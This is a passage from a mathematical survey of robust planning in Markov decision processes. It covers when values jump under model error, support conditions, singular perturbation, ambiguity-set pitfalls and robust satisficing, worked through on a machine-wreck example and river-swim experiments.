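The jump happens because the true model allows a transition that the planner's model rules out. Chatterjee (2011), in *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games*, proves that no such jump occurs when two models have the same support in every row. The theorem covers two-player games, with Markov decision processes as a special case, and a broad class of undiscounted objectives called parity objectives. A parity objective gives every state a number, and a run succeeds if the smallest number that recurs infinitely often is even. Reaching a goal is a parity objective if the goal is absorbing and has an even number, and all other states have odd numbers.

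Let $\theta$ be the largest ratio between corresponding positive probabilities in the two models, in either direction, minus 1. With $S$ states, the best achievable probabilities of success in the two models differ by at most

$$(1+\theta)^{2S}-1 .$$

The same bound holds for $(1-\gamma)V$ with rewards between 0 and 1 at any discount factor, so it also holds for the long-run average. With three states and probabilities accurate to within 1 per cent, the bound is 0.062. With a hundred states and the same accuracy, it exceeds 1, so it is useless. The planner would need ratios accurate to about 0.05 per cent to bring it down to 0.1.

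The bound must grow to some extent with the number of states. In Chatterjee's example, a walker starts in the middle of a line of $2n+1$ states and moves left or right with equal probability until reaching an end. If the probability of moving left rises from $\tfrac12$ to $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$, the chance of finishing at the left end rises from $\tfrac12$ to about $\tfrac12+n\varepsilon$. With $n=50$, an error of 0.001 per step raises this chance from 0.50 to 0.55. For small errors, the theorem's bound has the right order but is about eight times the actual change.

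Chatterjee also states the bound with $\theta$ replaced by $\varepsilon_A/\eta$, where $\varepsilon_A$ is the largest absolute difference between corresponding probabilities and $\eta$ is the smallest positive probability in the first model. This replacement is valid only if $\eta$ is instead the smallest positive probability across both models. If a probability is 0.01 in the first model and 0.001 in the second, the ratio is 10, so $\theta=9$, but $\varepsilon_A/\eta$ is 0.9. Continuity still holds, because once $\varepsilon_A$ is below $\eta/2$, no positive probability in the second model can be smaller than $\eta/2$.

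Chatterjee shows that the value can jump without the support condition, using the same two states as Solan and the objective of visiting the second state infinitely often. The probability of success is 0 if the first state never moves to the second, and 1 if it does so with any positive probability. The example has no decisions, so the discontinuity comes from the Markov chain and not from a badly chosen policy.

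Chatterjee calls the support condition necessary and sufficient, but it is necessary only in the sense that continuity can fail without it. Going from $b=0$ to a small positive $b$ also adds a transition to the machine's model, yet the average falls smoothly from 1 to $1/(1+b)$ because a broken machine returns to work. The condition is often realistic, the argument goes, because designers usually know which variables a step can change and are unsure only of the probabilities. That is plausible for a communication protocol, but for a physical machine, the unforeseen kinds of failure are the ones a planner would most want covered.

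### Why ratios matter

Solan's theorem is a geometric version of the same condition. The kernels that use only transitions from a given list form a convex set. The undiscounted value is continuous on the relative interior of this set, which consists of the kernels that give every listed transition a positive probability. Jumps can occur only at the boundary, where the probability of some listed transition reaches zero. Errors in the rewards never cause jumps, because an error of at most $\delta$ in every reward changes the average by at most $\delta$.

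A variation on the machine shows why absolute errors are the wrong measure near that boundary. Suppose that a wrecked machine gets replaced with probability $u$ per step and that there are no ordinary breakdowns. In run mode the machine then works for a share

$$\frac{u}{u+q}$$

of the time. If $u$ and $q$ are both 0.0001, the average reward is 0.5. Lowering $q$ by 0.0001 raises it to 1, and lowering $u$ by the same amount reduces it to 0. If both probabilities are one in a billion the average is still 0.5, so now an error of one in a billion suffices for either change. But if each probability is correct to within 10 per cent, the average stays between 0.45 and 0.55 at any scale.

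The general proof rests on a formula by Freidlin and Wentzell, which both Solan and Chatterjee use. The formula applies to a chain that can get from every state to every other. To find the long-run share of a state $s$, we choose one outgoing transition from each other state so that following the choices always leads to $s$. We multiply the chosen probabilities and add up the products over all such choices. The share of $s$ is this sum divided by the total of the sums for all states. For the machine with replacement, the only product for "working" is $u$ and the only product for "wreck" is $q$.

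Each product has fewer than $S$ factors, and no term is negative, so nothing cancels. If every probability changes by a factor of at most $1+\theta$, each sum changes by a factor of at most $(1+\theta)^S$ and the quotient by a factor of at most $(1+\theta)^{2S}$. To include discounting, Chatterjee adds an absorbing copy of each state, which the process enters with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step. A state's occupancy equals the probability of ending in its copy. The new transitions are identical in both models and add no error, so the bound does not contain the discount factor and still holds as $\gamma$ goes to 1.

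Solan had stated a stronger intermediate result, that a relative error of $\varepsilon$ in every probability changes the payoff by a factor between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. This bound ignores the way errors compound. If reaching a reward takes two successes in a row, raising the probability of each from 0.10 to 0.11 raises the chance of the reward by 21 per cent rather than 10. The continuity theorem still holds once the missing exponent is added, because it needs only some bound that vanishes with $\varepsilon$.

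When one model rules out a transition that the other allows, the ratio and the Kullback–Leibler distance are both infinite, so the bound gives no information.

### Singular perturbation

A recurrent class is a set of states that the process never leaves and in which it keeps visiting every state. With $q=0$, the machine in run mode has two recurrent classes: the wreck alone, and the working and broken-down states together. With any $q>0$, the wreck is the only recurrent class, and the other states become transient, so the process eventually leaves them for good. A small change that joins, splits or removes recurrent classes is called a singular perturbation. The rank of the matrix $I-P$ equals the number of states minus the number of recurrent classes, so it jumps from 1 to 2 as soon as $q$ is positive.

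Avrachenkov, Filar and colleagues (2016), in *Singularly perturbed linear programs and Markov decision processes*, show how the passage from discounted to average reward fits this pattern. Write $\lambda=(1-\gamma)/\gamma$ for the interest rate and $v$ for $(1-\gamma)V$. The optimal discounted values minimize a weighted sum of the $v(s)$, with positive weights, subject to

$$(1+\lambda)\,v(s)-\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\ \ge\ \lambda\, r(s,a)\qquad\text{for every } s,a.$$

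Setting $\lambda=0$ in this program removes the rewards from the constraints, and the minimum over non-negative values is then zero for any problem. The correct limit keeps the terms proportional to $\lambda$ as a further set of constraints with new variables $h(s)$:

$$v(s)\ge\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s'),\qquad v(s)+h(s)-\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,h(s')\ \ge\ r(s,a).$$

This is the standard linear program for average reward. Earlier work had traced such discontinuities to a loss of rank in the constraint matrix. Avrachenkov and colleagues treat a case in which the matrix keeps its full rank, and the discontinuity arises because no solution of the program at $\lambda=0$ satisfies all its inequalities strictly.

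The same program locates the machine's jump. In run mode with $b=0$, the discounted solution is $v=\lambda/(\lambda+q)$, so the answer depends on which of two small numbers is smaller. In the limiting program, the second constraint for the working state becomes

$$v+q\,\big(h_{\text{working}}-h_{\text{wreck}}\big)\ge 1 .$$

If $q$ is positive, $v=0$ is feasible with a difference in $h$ of $1/q$, which is the total reward the machine collects before its wreck. As $q$ shrinks, the difference grows without limit. At $q=0$ the difference drops out of the constraint, which then forces $v$ to be at least 1.

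### When the process keeps returning

If damage is never permanent, the average reward changes in proportion to the error. For a policy whose chain has a single recurrent class, let $g$ be the average reward in the planner's model. The bias $h(s)$ measures how much more total reward a start in $s$ brings than the average rate would suggest. The two satisfy

$$g+h(s)=r(s)+\sum_{s'}P_s(s')\,h(s').$$

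Replacing $P_s$ with a true row within total variation $\varepsilon$ of it changes the last sum by at most $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{span}(h)$. Averaging the equation over a long run of the true system cancels the values of $h$, because each visited state's value appears once as the next state's and once as the current state's. The true average therefore differs from $g$ by at most $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{span}(h)$.

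In the planner's model of the machine with replacement, there are no wrecks, so the span is $1/u$, the average number of steps it takes to replace a wreck. If the true wreck probability is 0.001, running the machine gives the following averages.

| Average steps to replace a wreck | Bound on the loss | True average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.990 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.909 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.500 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.091 |
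| never | infinite | 0 |

Repair time thus has the role that the effective horizon has under discounting, and the jump is the limit of ever steeper slopes.

*Markov Chain Estimation, Approximation, and Aggregation for Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* (Ortner, 2025) proves a version for whole decision problems. The diameter $D$ of a model is the largest expected time needed to get from one state to another, using the fastest policy for each pair. It is finite exactly when every state is reachable from every other. With rewards between 0 and 1, the span of the optimal bias is at most $D$. Therefore, in any system whose transition probabilities are within $\varepsilon$ of the model's in total variation for every state and action, the model's optimal policy earns an average reward within $D\varepsilon$ of its average reward in the model.

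The true system need not have a finite diameter, but this helps less than it seems to. If wrecks are replaced with probability $u$ in the model but never in reality, then $\varepsilon$ is at least $u$ and $D$ is at least $1/u$, so the bound is at least 1.

A second bound by Ortner uses Kemeny's constant, the expected time to reach a state drawn at random from the chain's long-run distribution. This time is the same from every starting state. It can be far smaller than the diameter because states that the chain rarely visits get little weight. But the bound requires the policy's possible transitions to be the same in both models.

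Ortner's example shows that the dependence on $D$ is real. A chain moves between two states with a small probability $s$ in each direction. If $s=0.001$ and the probability in one direction rises to 0.0015, this error of 0.0005 shifts the long-run shares of time in the two states from 50–50 to 60–40. Ortner says that the real world is full of mistakes from which no policy can recover, and restricts the theory to problems without them.

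Solan and Vieille (2002), in *Perturbed Markov chains*, ask which transition probabilities have to be accurate. For a chain that visits all its states, consider how often it leaves each group of states in the long run, and let $\zeta$ be the lowest of these frequencies. This is a form of conductance, and it is small when some group is nearly isolated. Solan and Vieille require small relative errors only for transitions whose long-run frequency is at least a small multiple of $\zeta$. The probabilities of rarer transitions may be wrong by any factor, or the transitions may be missing altogether, and every state's long-run share still changes by only a small factor.

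This relaxes the support condition but does not remove it, because whether a missing transition is harmless depends on how well connected the rest of the chain is. The constants are too large for the bound to be useful in practice. The bound on the relative change in a long-run share is 486 times the relative error in the probabilities for three states, and about 142,000 times for five.

Their paper also shows what goes wrong if a planner checks accuracy only among everyday states. Two such states, $a$ and $b$, alternate, and each moves to a third state $c$ with a small probability. From $c$ the chain returns with probability 0.00001 per step. If the probability of moving to $c$ is 0.001, the chain spends 99 per cent of its time there. If it is 0.0000001, the share is 1 per cent. Both probabilities are negligible compared with those of moving between $a$ and $b$. A check restricted to $a$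 and $b$ can confirm how the chain divides its time between them, but not how much time it spends in $c$.

### A robust set that can leak everywhere

In response to these results, a planner might allow transitions to the wreck in the ambiguity set. Suppose that each row's set is a total variation ball of radius $\sigma$ over all three states. The adversary can then send the machine to the wreck with probability $\sigma$ at every step, in run mode and in safe mode, and keep it there. Every policy has a worst-case average reward of 0, whether $\sigma$ is $0.05$ or $10^{-9}$, so the planner can't use the robust criterion to choose between them. The same happens in any problem where the ambiguity set lets every action lead to an absorbing state with the lowest reward.

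If the planner is certain that safe mode cannot wreck the machine, only run mode's transition row needs an ambiguity ball. Running then has a worst-case average of 0 and safe mode keeps its 0.9, so the planner chooses safe mode at any positive radius. It would give up any amount of reward to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance of a wreck per step. A Kullback–Leibler set centred on a model without wrecks has the opposite defect, because it leaves the ranking and the guaranteed value unchanged even though the guarantee is worthless if wrecks are possible at all.

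One remedy is to compare how the values approach their common limit. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that rectangular sets built from the usual distances always have a Blackwell optimal policy that picks a fixed action in each state and is also optimal for the worst-case average. When every row has the same radius, the worst-case discounted value of running is $1/(1-\gamma(1-\sigma))$ and that of safe mode is 0.9 times as much, so running is better for every $\gamma$. In effect, the planner maximizes the reward collected before the wreck, which at $\sigma=0.05$ is 20 for running and 18 for safe mode. This ranking depends on the assumption that both modes are equally likely to end in a wreck.

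Some ambiguity sets contain no worst-case model. In an example by Grand-Clément and colleagues, the process starts in a state with reward 0 and leaves it with probability $\alpha$. It enters an absorbing state with reward $-1$ with probability at most $\alpha(1-\alpha)$. If it leaves but does not enter that state, it moves to an absorbing state with reward 0. The worst average reward for a given $\alpha>0$ is $-(1-\alpha)$, which approaches $-1$ as $\alpha$ shrinks. But in the limiting model, where $\alpha=0$, the process never leaves and the average is 0, so no model in the set attains $-1$.

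Discounting hides the problem. The worst model has $\alpha=0.091$ at $\gamma=0.99$ and $\alpha=0.0099$ at $\gamma=0.9999$. A planner who computes the worst kernel as the discount factor approaches 1 and then evaluates the limiting kernel concludes that the worst average is 0. Grand-Clément and colleagues show that this cannot happen for sets with finitely many corners, such as total variation balls, or for sets in which every chain has one recurrent class. They add that earlier papers on robust average reward had overlooked the question.

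### Assumptions in recent work

Most recent theory on robust average reward excludes the jump by assumption. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (Yang, Chen and Chi, 2026) assumes that every stationary policy has exactly one recurrent class under every kernel in a total variation set. This "unichain" condition makes the average reward independent of the starting state. It also makes any problem with an absorbing state trivial, because that state would be the only recurrent class for every policy and kernel, and every policy's average reward would equal the reward in that state.

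Under the condition, Yang and colleagues prove that the best robust average is at most $\sigma H_0$ below the best nominal one, where $H_0$ is the span of the optimal nominal bias (or 1, if that is larger). If replacing a wreck takes 100 steps on average and the nominal model has no wrecks, $H_0$ is 100, so a radius of 0.001 lowers the best average by at most 0.1. At a radius of 0.01, the bound reaches 1 and the adversary can cancel the replacements, which gives the wreck its own recurrent class and violates the assumption. A planner can therefore read the condition as a limit on the radius, set by the slowest recovery in the nominal model.

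Yang and colleagues use the condition to determine, up to logarithmic factors, how many samples are needed to learn a robust policy. When the target accuracy is finer than about $\sigma H_0$, the number includes a term proportional to $\sigma H_\sigma^2$, where $H_\sigma$ is the span of the robust bias. Learning therefore takes more samples when worst-case recovery is slow, even if recovery is certain.

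Chen, Wang and Si (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, point out that conventional ambiguity sets can contain kernels that are not unichain, for which the standard one-step equations fail. They start from a nominal model that settles into a single long-run distribution under every policy, and they use Kullback–Leibler or related sets with a small radius. Such sets cannot add a transition. Removing a transition of probability $p$ requires a Kullback–Leibler radius of at least $-\log(1-p)$, so if the radius is below this value for the rarest transition, every kernel in the set has the same support as the nominal model. This choice of set therefore guarantees Chatterjee's condition, which ensures continuity inside the set but does not cover a true model with an extra transition.

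Researchers in formal verification make the same assumption explicitly. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) assumes "Constant-Support" to prove that total reward is continuous in the environment's choices. Under this assumption, the environment cannot affect which groups of states the process can stay in forever.

A weaker requirement is that the robust one-step equation have a solution whose average reward is the same from every state. Wang and Si prove in *Bellman Optimality of Average-Reward Robust Markov Decision Processes with a Constant Gain* (2025) that such a solution exists if, roughly, the adversary's kernels can connect all states except those that the process visits only finitely often. Lu, Chen and Si observe that this condition on the whole ambiguity set does not translate directly into a condition on the nominal kernel and the radius, which a planner can check,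 and they look for conditions of that kind.

The value can collapse even when the average is constant. With full balls of radius 0.05 over the machine's three states, the equation has a regular solution in which the average is 0 and a working machine has a bias 20 higher than a wrecked one.

*Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) lets the long-run average depend on the starting state instead of requiring it to be constant. Its equations rank actions first by the long-run average they lead to and only then by the reward collected on the way. They can represent a machine that averages 0.952 while it works and 0 once wrecked, provided no kernel in the set connects the two states. If the true kernel connects them, the average from the working state is still 0.

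## Planning methods that limit the loss outside the set

The floors derived so far limit how much a given policy can lose. But some policies lose value faster than others as the true model moves away, so a planner can also choose a policy that loses value slowly. The methods below limit or minimize the rate of loss over every possible model, including those outside any ambiguity set.

### A limit on the rate of loss

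The idea of limiting the loss outside the set goes back to *Extending Scope of Robust Optimization* (Ben-Tal, Boyd and Nemirovski, 2006). It gives the example of a communication network that must handle ordinary traffic with small delays. Building the network to handle exceptional traffic equally well would cost too much, but it should not fail completely under that traffic. The paper therefore treats the uncertainty set as the data's normal range. A solution must satisfy every constraint when the data are inside the range. When they are outside it, the violation may be at most $\alpha$ times their distance from the range, where $\alpha$ is a constant called the "global sensitivity". Later work calls the approach globalized robust optimization.

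Applied to a policy's value, the rule is to find the highest promise $\sigma$ for which some policy satisfies

$$V^\pi_P\ \ge\ \sigma-\alpha\,d(P,\mathcal P)\qquad\text{for every kernel }P.$$

As $\alpha$ grows, this becomes ordinary robust planning, and with discounting it does so at a finite $\alpha$. By the linear bound, no policy loses more than 9,900 per unit of distance at $\gamma=0.99$, so a higher limit has no effect.

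A lower limit can change the decision. Suppose that only run mode's transitions are in doubt, and that the planner's set again allows breakdown probabilities up to 0.05. With a wreck probability of $q$, running earns at least $1/(0.010495+0.99q)$. The highest promise that running can support is the minimum over $q$ of this value plus $\alpha q$, which is

$$\sigma=2\sqrt{\alpha/0.99}-0.0106\,\alpha$$

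for any $\alpha$ below about 9,000. At $\alpha=5{,}000$ the promise falls from 95.28 to 89.1. Safe mode still promises 90, so the planner switches to it without having put a single wreck in the ambiguity set.

The planner still has to list the wreck as possible, because Ben-Tal and colleagues apply the rule only to "physically possible" data. They also let each block of data have its own sensitivity. The planner can use both features to record that one of the machine's modes is better understood than the other.

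*Globalized Robust Markov Perfect Equilibrium for Discounted Stochastic Games* (Ghosh, Sharma and Shukla, 2019) applies the rule to uncertain transition probabilities in a game between an intrusion detector and the attackers of a sensor network. It uses one sensitivity for the whole game and proves that an equilibrium exists when each player has finitely many actions. *Globalized distributionally robust optimization problems under the moment-based framework* (Ding, Huang and Wang, 2020) lets the allowed violation be any distance-like function of the true distribution and its normal range, so the violation need not grow linearly.

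### A fixed target and the smallest slope

It is hard to say in advance what rate of loss is acceptable. Long, Sim and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Satisficing*, ask the planner for an acceptable target instead and then minimize the rate. For a target $\tau$, the decision problem becomes

$$\min_{\pi,\;k\ge0}\ k\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad V^\pi_P\ \ge\ \tau-k\,d(P,\hat P)\quad\text{for every kernel }P.$$

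The distance is now measured from the nominal model $\hat P$, so there is no ambiguity set to choose. The smallest $k$ that works for a policy is its fragility. Fragility is zero if the policy meets the target under every model, and infinite if it misses the target under $\hat P$. *Robust Bayesian Satisficing* (2023) explains this for a learner that recomputes fragility in every round.

Suppose the machine's nominal model has no breakdowns and the target is 90. The worst model at distance $q$ sends a running machine to the wreck with probability $q$, so running earns $1/(0.01+0.99q)$. This stays above the target until $q$ reaches 0.0011. The shortfall from the target per unit of distance is largest, about 4,630, at $q\approx0.0047$, where running earns 68.4. Running is therefore guaranteed to earn at least $90-4{,}630\,q$.

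If the planner knows safe mode's transitions exactly, safe mode always earns 90 and its slope is 0, so satisficing picks safe mode. If a wreck is equally possible in both modes, safe mode earns $0.9/(0.01+0.99q)$. This equals the target at $q=0$ and falls below it for any larger $q$, with a slope of 8,910, so satisficing picks run mode.

Both choices are right given what the planner assumed. When both modes carry the same risk, running earns more at every $q$. But if the planner assumes equal risk and only running is dangerous, with a wreck probability of 0.01, running earns 50.25 when safe mode would have earned 90. A uniform distance treats both actions alike, so it does not show which one is dangerous.

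The planner can make the better choice without knowing safe mode perfectly. Suppose safe mode's wreck probability is at most a fraction $c$ of run mode's. Its slope is then $8{,}910\,c$, and satisficing picks it whenever $c$ is below 0.52. The planner can set $c$ from records without a wreck. After $n$ such steps, the 95 per cent upper limit on the wreck probability is about $3/n$. If the factory has 2,000 of these steps in safe mode and 1,000 in run mode, the ratio of the two limits gives $c=0.5$, just low enough for satisficing to pick safe mode.

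*Robust Satisficing Gaussian Process Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) also considers a second criterion, which picks the action that meets the target out to the largest radius. For run mode, that radius is 0.0011. Safe mode has no margin above 90, so its radius is zero for any positive $c$, and the criterion picks run mode unless safe mode is perfectly safe. Unlike the slope, this criterion does not account for how bad the outcome gets once the target is missed.

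The slope $k$ also helps derive guarantees from data. *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing* (2024) proves for Wasserstein distance that, with high probability, the true expected loss is at most the target plus $k\,r_N$. Here $r_N$ shrinks as the number of samples $N$ grows, and $k$ never exceeds the Lipschitz constant of the loss. This bound covers sampling error but not a mismatch between a simulator and reality. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) uses fragility-scaled scores on held-out cases to bound the probability of missing the target, without assumptions about the tails of the distribution. Like other calibration methods, this works only if the held-out cases resemble future ones.

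### A price on divergence

A planner can also let the adversary choose any kernel at all but charge for departures from the nominal one. With KL divergence and a price $\theta$ per unit, a policy's penalized value $U$ satisfies

$$U(s)=r(s,\pi(s))+\gamma\min_p\Big\{\sum_{s'}p(s')\,U(s')+\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\hat P_s)\Big\}.$$

The minimum equals

$$-\theta\log\sum_{s'}\hat P_s(s')\,e^{-U(s')/\theta}.$$

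To see this, let $q$ be the nominal distribution reweighted in proportion to $e^{-U(s')/\theta}$. For any $p$, the expression in braces equals the stated minimum plus $\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$. That term is never negative and is zero at $p=q$.

The true row $P^\circ_s$ cannot do better than the minimum. If $\kappa(s)$ is its divergence from the nominal row, then

$$U(s)\le r(s,\pi(s))+\gamma\sum_{s'}P^\circ_s(s')\,U(s')+\gamma\theta\,\kappa(s).$$

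Unrolling this inequality along the true process, as in the value-difference identity, gives

$$V^\pi_{P^\circ}(s_0)\ \ge\ U(s_0)-\frac{\gamma\theta}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^\circ(s)\,\kappa(s),$$

where $d^\circ$ is the policy's true occupancy. This floor holds for every true kernel. The planner can also find the policy with the highest $U$ by the usual repeated one-step updates, because each state has its own separate minimization.

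The floor guarantees nothing when the true model contains a transition that the nominal model rules out in a state the policy visits, because $\kappa$ is then infinite. Suppose the true probability that running wrecks the machine is 0.001, so that running earns 91.0. The results below use $\theta=100$ and the largest $\kappa$ in place of the average.

| Nominal wreck probability | Penalized value | Floor |
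|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 92.5 | 90.6 |
| one in a million | 100.0 | 41.5 |
| one in a billion | 100.0 | −26.9 |
| 0 | 100.0 | minus infinity |

The floor is very good if the planner's estimate of the event's probability has the right order of magnitude, but it is useless if the planner's model omits the event. Lowering $\theta$ helps when the event is rare but listed. At $\theta=14.3$ the second row's floor rises to about 90.2, but the planner would need to know the true probability roughly to choose that value. No value of $\theta$ helps in the last row, where the event is missing. Satisficing with KL divergence has the same gap, since its constraint doesn't limit the loss under a model at infinite distance.

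### Satisficing with flow constraints

Ruan, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Satisficing MDPs*, bring the target-based approach to Markov decision processes. They start from a linear program whose variables $u(s,a)$ are the planned discounted numbers of visits to each state and action. With a starting distribution $\mu$, the nominal problem maximizes $\sum r(s,a)\,u(s,a)$ subject to a flow constraint for every state,

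$$\sum_a u(s,a)\ \le\ \mu(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}\hat P(s\mid s',a')\,u(s',a').$$

The planned visits to a state can't exceed the number that start there plus the number that arrive from elsewhere. The policy chooses each action in a state with probability equal to that action's share of the state's planned visits.

Under another kernel $P$, fewer visits may arrive than the plan assumes. Ruan and colleagues allow this, but limit the gap in proportion to the distance:

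$$\begin{aligned}\min_{u\ge0,\;k\ge0}\quad&\sum_s w_s k_s\\ \text{subject to}\quad&\sum_a u(s,a)-\mu(s)-\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,u(s',a')\ \le\ k_s\,\|P-\hat P\|\quad\text{for every } s \text{ and } P,\\ &\sum_{s,a}r(s,a)\,u(s,a)\ \ge\ \tau.\end{aligned}$$

The weights $w_s$ are usually all 1. At $P=\hat P$ the right-hand side is zero, so the plan must satisfy the nominal flow constraints and still reach the target. If $\tau$ equals the best nominal return, the solution is a nominal policy. A higher $\tau$ makes the program infeasible, and a lower one allows smaller slopes.

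As written, the program has infinitely many constraints, one for each state and kernel. Duality replaces them with a finite conic program. For a given state $s$, let $q_s$ be the vector with an entry for every transition, equal to $\gamma u(s',a')$ for transitions from $(s',a')$ into $s$ and zero for all others. The flow into $s$ is then the inner product $P\cdot q_s$. The new program looks for a vector $\alpha_s$ that is constant within each row and a vector $\beta_s\ge0$ such that

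$$\sum_a u(s,a)-\mu(s)\ \le\ \hat P\cdot(q_s-\beta_s),\qquad k_s=\|q_s-\alpha_s-\beta_s\|_* .$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual norm, the largest inner product with any vector of norm 1. Such vectors are sufficient for a simple reason. The rows of $P$ and $\hat P$ both sum to one, so $\alpha_s$ drops out of the difference. Probabilities can't be negative, so $P\cdot\beta_s\ge0$. Hence

$$P\cdot q_s\ \ge\ \hat P\cdot(q_s-\beta_s)-k_s\|P-\hat P\|,$$

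which implies the flow constraint for every $P$ at once. Strong duality shows that nothing is lost by restricting the search to such vectors.

Unlike ordinary robust planning problems, the resulting problem can't be solved by dynamic programming, and a commercial solver slows down quickly as the problem grows. The solver takes 8.5 seconds with 10 states and 10 actions, and more than nine minutes with 17 of each. Ruan and colleagues' algorithm takes about nine seconds on the larger problem, stopping within 5 per cent of the optimum.

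### From missing visits to lost return

The program limits violations of flow constraints, and Ruan and colleagues give no theorem about the return. A short argument supplies one. Let $e(s)$ be the left-hand side of the soft constraint under the true kernel, the number of visits to $s$ that the plan counts on but nothing supplies. Each such visit costs whatever the policy would have gone on to earn from $s$. In symbols,

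$$\sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,u(s,a)-V^\pi_{P^\circ}(\mu)=\sum_s e(s)\,V^\pi_{P^\circ}(s),$$

where $V^\pi_{P^\circ}(\mu)$ is the true value averaged over starting states. With rewards between 0 and 1 it follows that

$$V^\pi_{P^\circ}(\mu)\ \ge\ \tau-\frac{\|P^\circ-\hat P\|}{1-\gamma}\sum_s k_s .$$

Limiting the violations therefore limits the loss of return. For a machine that always runs, the nominal plan counts on 100 discounted visits to the working state. If the true wreck probability is 0.01, the true kernel leaves 0.99 of a visit unsupplied, which is the size of the violation. The true value of a working machine is 50.25, and multiplying it by the violation gives the same loss of 49.75 as before.

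The bound is loose because it counts every missing visit as a loss of $1/(1-\gamma)$. With equal weights, the program penalizes a missing visit to a worthless state as much as one to a valuable state, although the first causes no loss. A planner with rough estimates of the state values could use them as the weights.

The floor $\underline V-L(\varepsilon)$ already limits a robust policy's loss outside its set, although robust planning doesn't try to reduce violations there. Ruan and colleagues present the slopes as protection that a robust policy lacks, because a robust formulation places no limit on those violations. Since the floor does limit the loss, the question is whether satisficing finds policies with noticeably smaller losses.

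For the machine, the program makes the same choices as before. With a target of 90 and largest-row total variation as the distance, reaching the target takes 90 planned visits in run mode and 100 in safe mode. If the transitions of both modes are equally uncertain, the flow slopes for the working state are 89 for run mode and 99 for safe mode, so the program picks run mode. If safe mode's transitions are fixed, its slope is zero, so the program picks safe mode.

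### The river-swim experiment

Ruan and colleagues test the method on "river swim", a standard problem in which a swimmer moves left or right along ten positions. The best reward is at the far right, and the discount factor is 0.85. Each planner receives the true kernel. For each setting, they then compute what the resulting policy earns under 1,000 corrupted versions of that kernel. The "predicted return" is the target for a satisficing planner, the robust value for a robust planner, and the ordinary optimum for a nominal planner. The robust radius is measured as the sum of absolute differences in each row. The last column is the predicted return plus the reported median difference.

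| Planner | Predicted return | Median difference | Median return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 58.6 | −4.4 | 54.2 |
| Satisficing, target 90% of nominal | 52.7 | +0.9 | 53.6 |
| Satisficing, target 80% | 46.9 | +6.1 | 53.0 |
| Satisficing, target 50% | 29.3 | +23.6 | 52.9 |
| Robust, radius 0.3 | 38.6 | +15.6 | 54.2 |
| Robust, radius 1.5 | 11.3 | +43.0 | 54.3 |

Ruan and colleagues emphasize that satisficing predicts much higher returns than robust planning and still usually achieves them. With the target at 80 per cent, satisficing predicts 46.9 and its median return is 6.1 higher, whereas the robust planner with radius 0.3 predicts 38.6 and its median return is 15.6 higher. But the median returns in the last column hardly vary, and those of the satisficing policies are slightly lower than the others. The margins differ mainly because the predictions do. The user picks the target, and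 could also have picked 46.9 for a nominal planner, whose median return is 7.3 higher than that. The same pattern appears in the other two problems, machine replacement and a grid world.

A further test plots individual returns against the amount of contamination, measured as the summed absolute difference over all 20 rows of the kernel. Contamination reaches about 30 out of a possible 40, so the most corrupted kernels have little in common with the original. With satisficing at targets of 80 and 85 per cent, most returns still reach the predicted value. With the robust planners, nearly half of the returns, and in some cases most of them, fall short. However, these planners use radii of only 0.05 and 0.1, which were chosen because their predictions come close to the returns they earn. A prediction near the middle of the returns will fail about half the time, whichever method produced it.

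A separate experiment gives better evidence that the policies themselves improve. The planners have only a limited sample, mostly between 10 and 140 transitions, and cross-validation selects their targets and radii. Over 5,000 test trajectories, satisficing has the best average and the best 10th, 20th and 30th percentiles in most cases. This result supports the method when the nominal model is wrong because data are limited. It provides little evidence about traps, because a swimmer in this problem can get back from any position.

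### Robust policies in disguise

*Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (Kurtz and van Parys, 2026) examines whether satisficing can find solutions that robust planning cannot. It proves that, under common convexity conditions, some satisficing solution is also an ordinary robust solution for a suitable radius. The conditions are that the cost is convex in the decision and concave in the uncertain parameters, and that the decision and parameters each range over a compact convex set.

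Setting a target is an indirect way of setting the radius, as a graph of worst-case cost against radius shows. For any decision the curve is concave, and the satisficing guarantee is a straight line above it, starting at the target. At the smallest possible slope, the line touches the curve. Under the convexity conditions, no other decision can have a lower worst-case cost at the radius where they touch, because otherwise some decision would allow a smaller slope. For the machine with both modes in doubt, the line for running touches the curve at $q\approx0.0047$, and a planner using a total variation ball of that radius would also choose to run.

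Convexity fails if the planner must choose one mode and keep to it. Suppose the planner knows safe mode exactly and can also choose a "gentle" mode, which earns 0.93 per step with half of run mode's wreck probability. Run mode has the best worst-case value up to $q=0.0011$, and safe mode does beyond that, so gentle mode is not the robust choice at any radius. With a target of 92, however, satisficing picks gentle mode, because safe mode falls short of the target and gentle mode has a slope of about 3,700, compared with about 5,090 for run mode. Kurtz and van Parys give a similar example with three decisions.

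If the planner may randomize at every step, it can meet the target of 92 with a slope of only 1,780 by running on about 20 per cent of steps and using safe mode otherwise. This policy is again robust-optimal at the radius where run mode and safe mode tie, because every mixture of the two is robust-optimal there.

However, *Robust Conic Satisficing* (2021) reports that in the numerical studies by Long and colleagues, the satisficing solutions as a family dominated the robust ones. It also cites work on supervised learning in which satisficing generally did better when the target and the radius were chosen by cross-validation. These results don't contradict the theorem, which guarantees only that some satisficing solution is robust. When several solutions tie, a solver may return a different one. A target may also be easier to tune than a radius, even if varying either one produces the same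 set of decisions. The theorem also does not directly apply to Ruan and colleagues' program, which has uncertainty in the constraints, because the theorem concerns a single decision with uncertainty only in the objective.

### Regret at every radius

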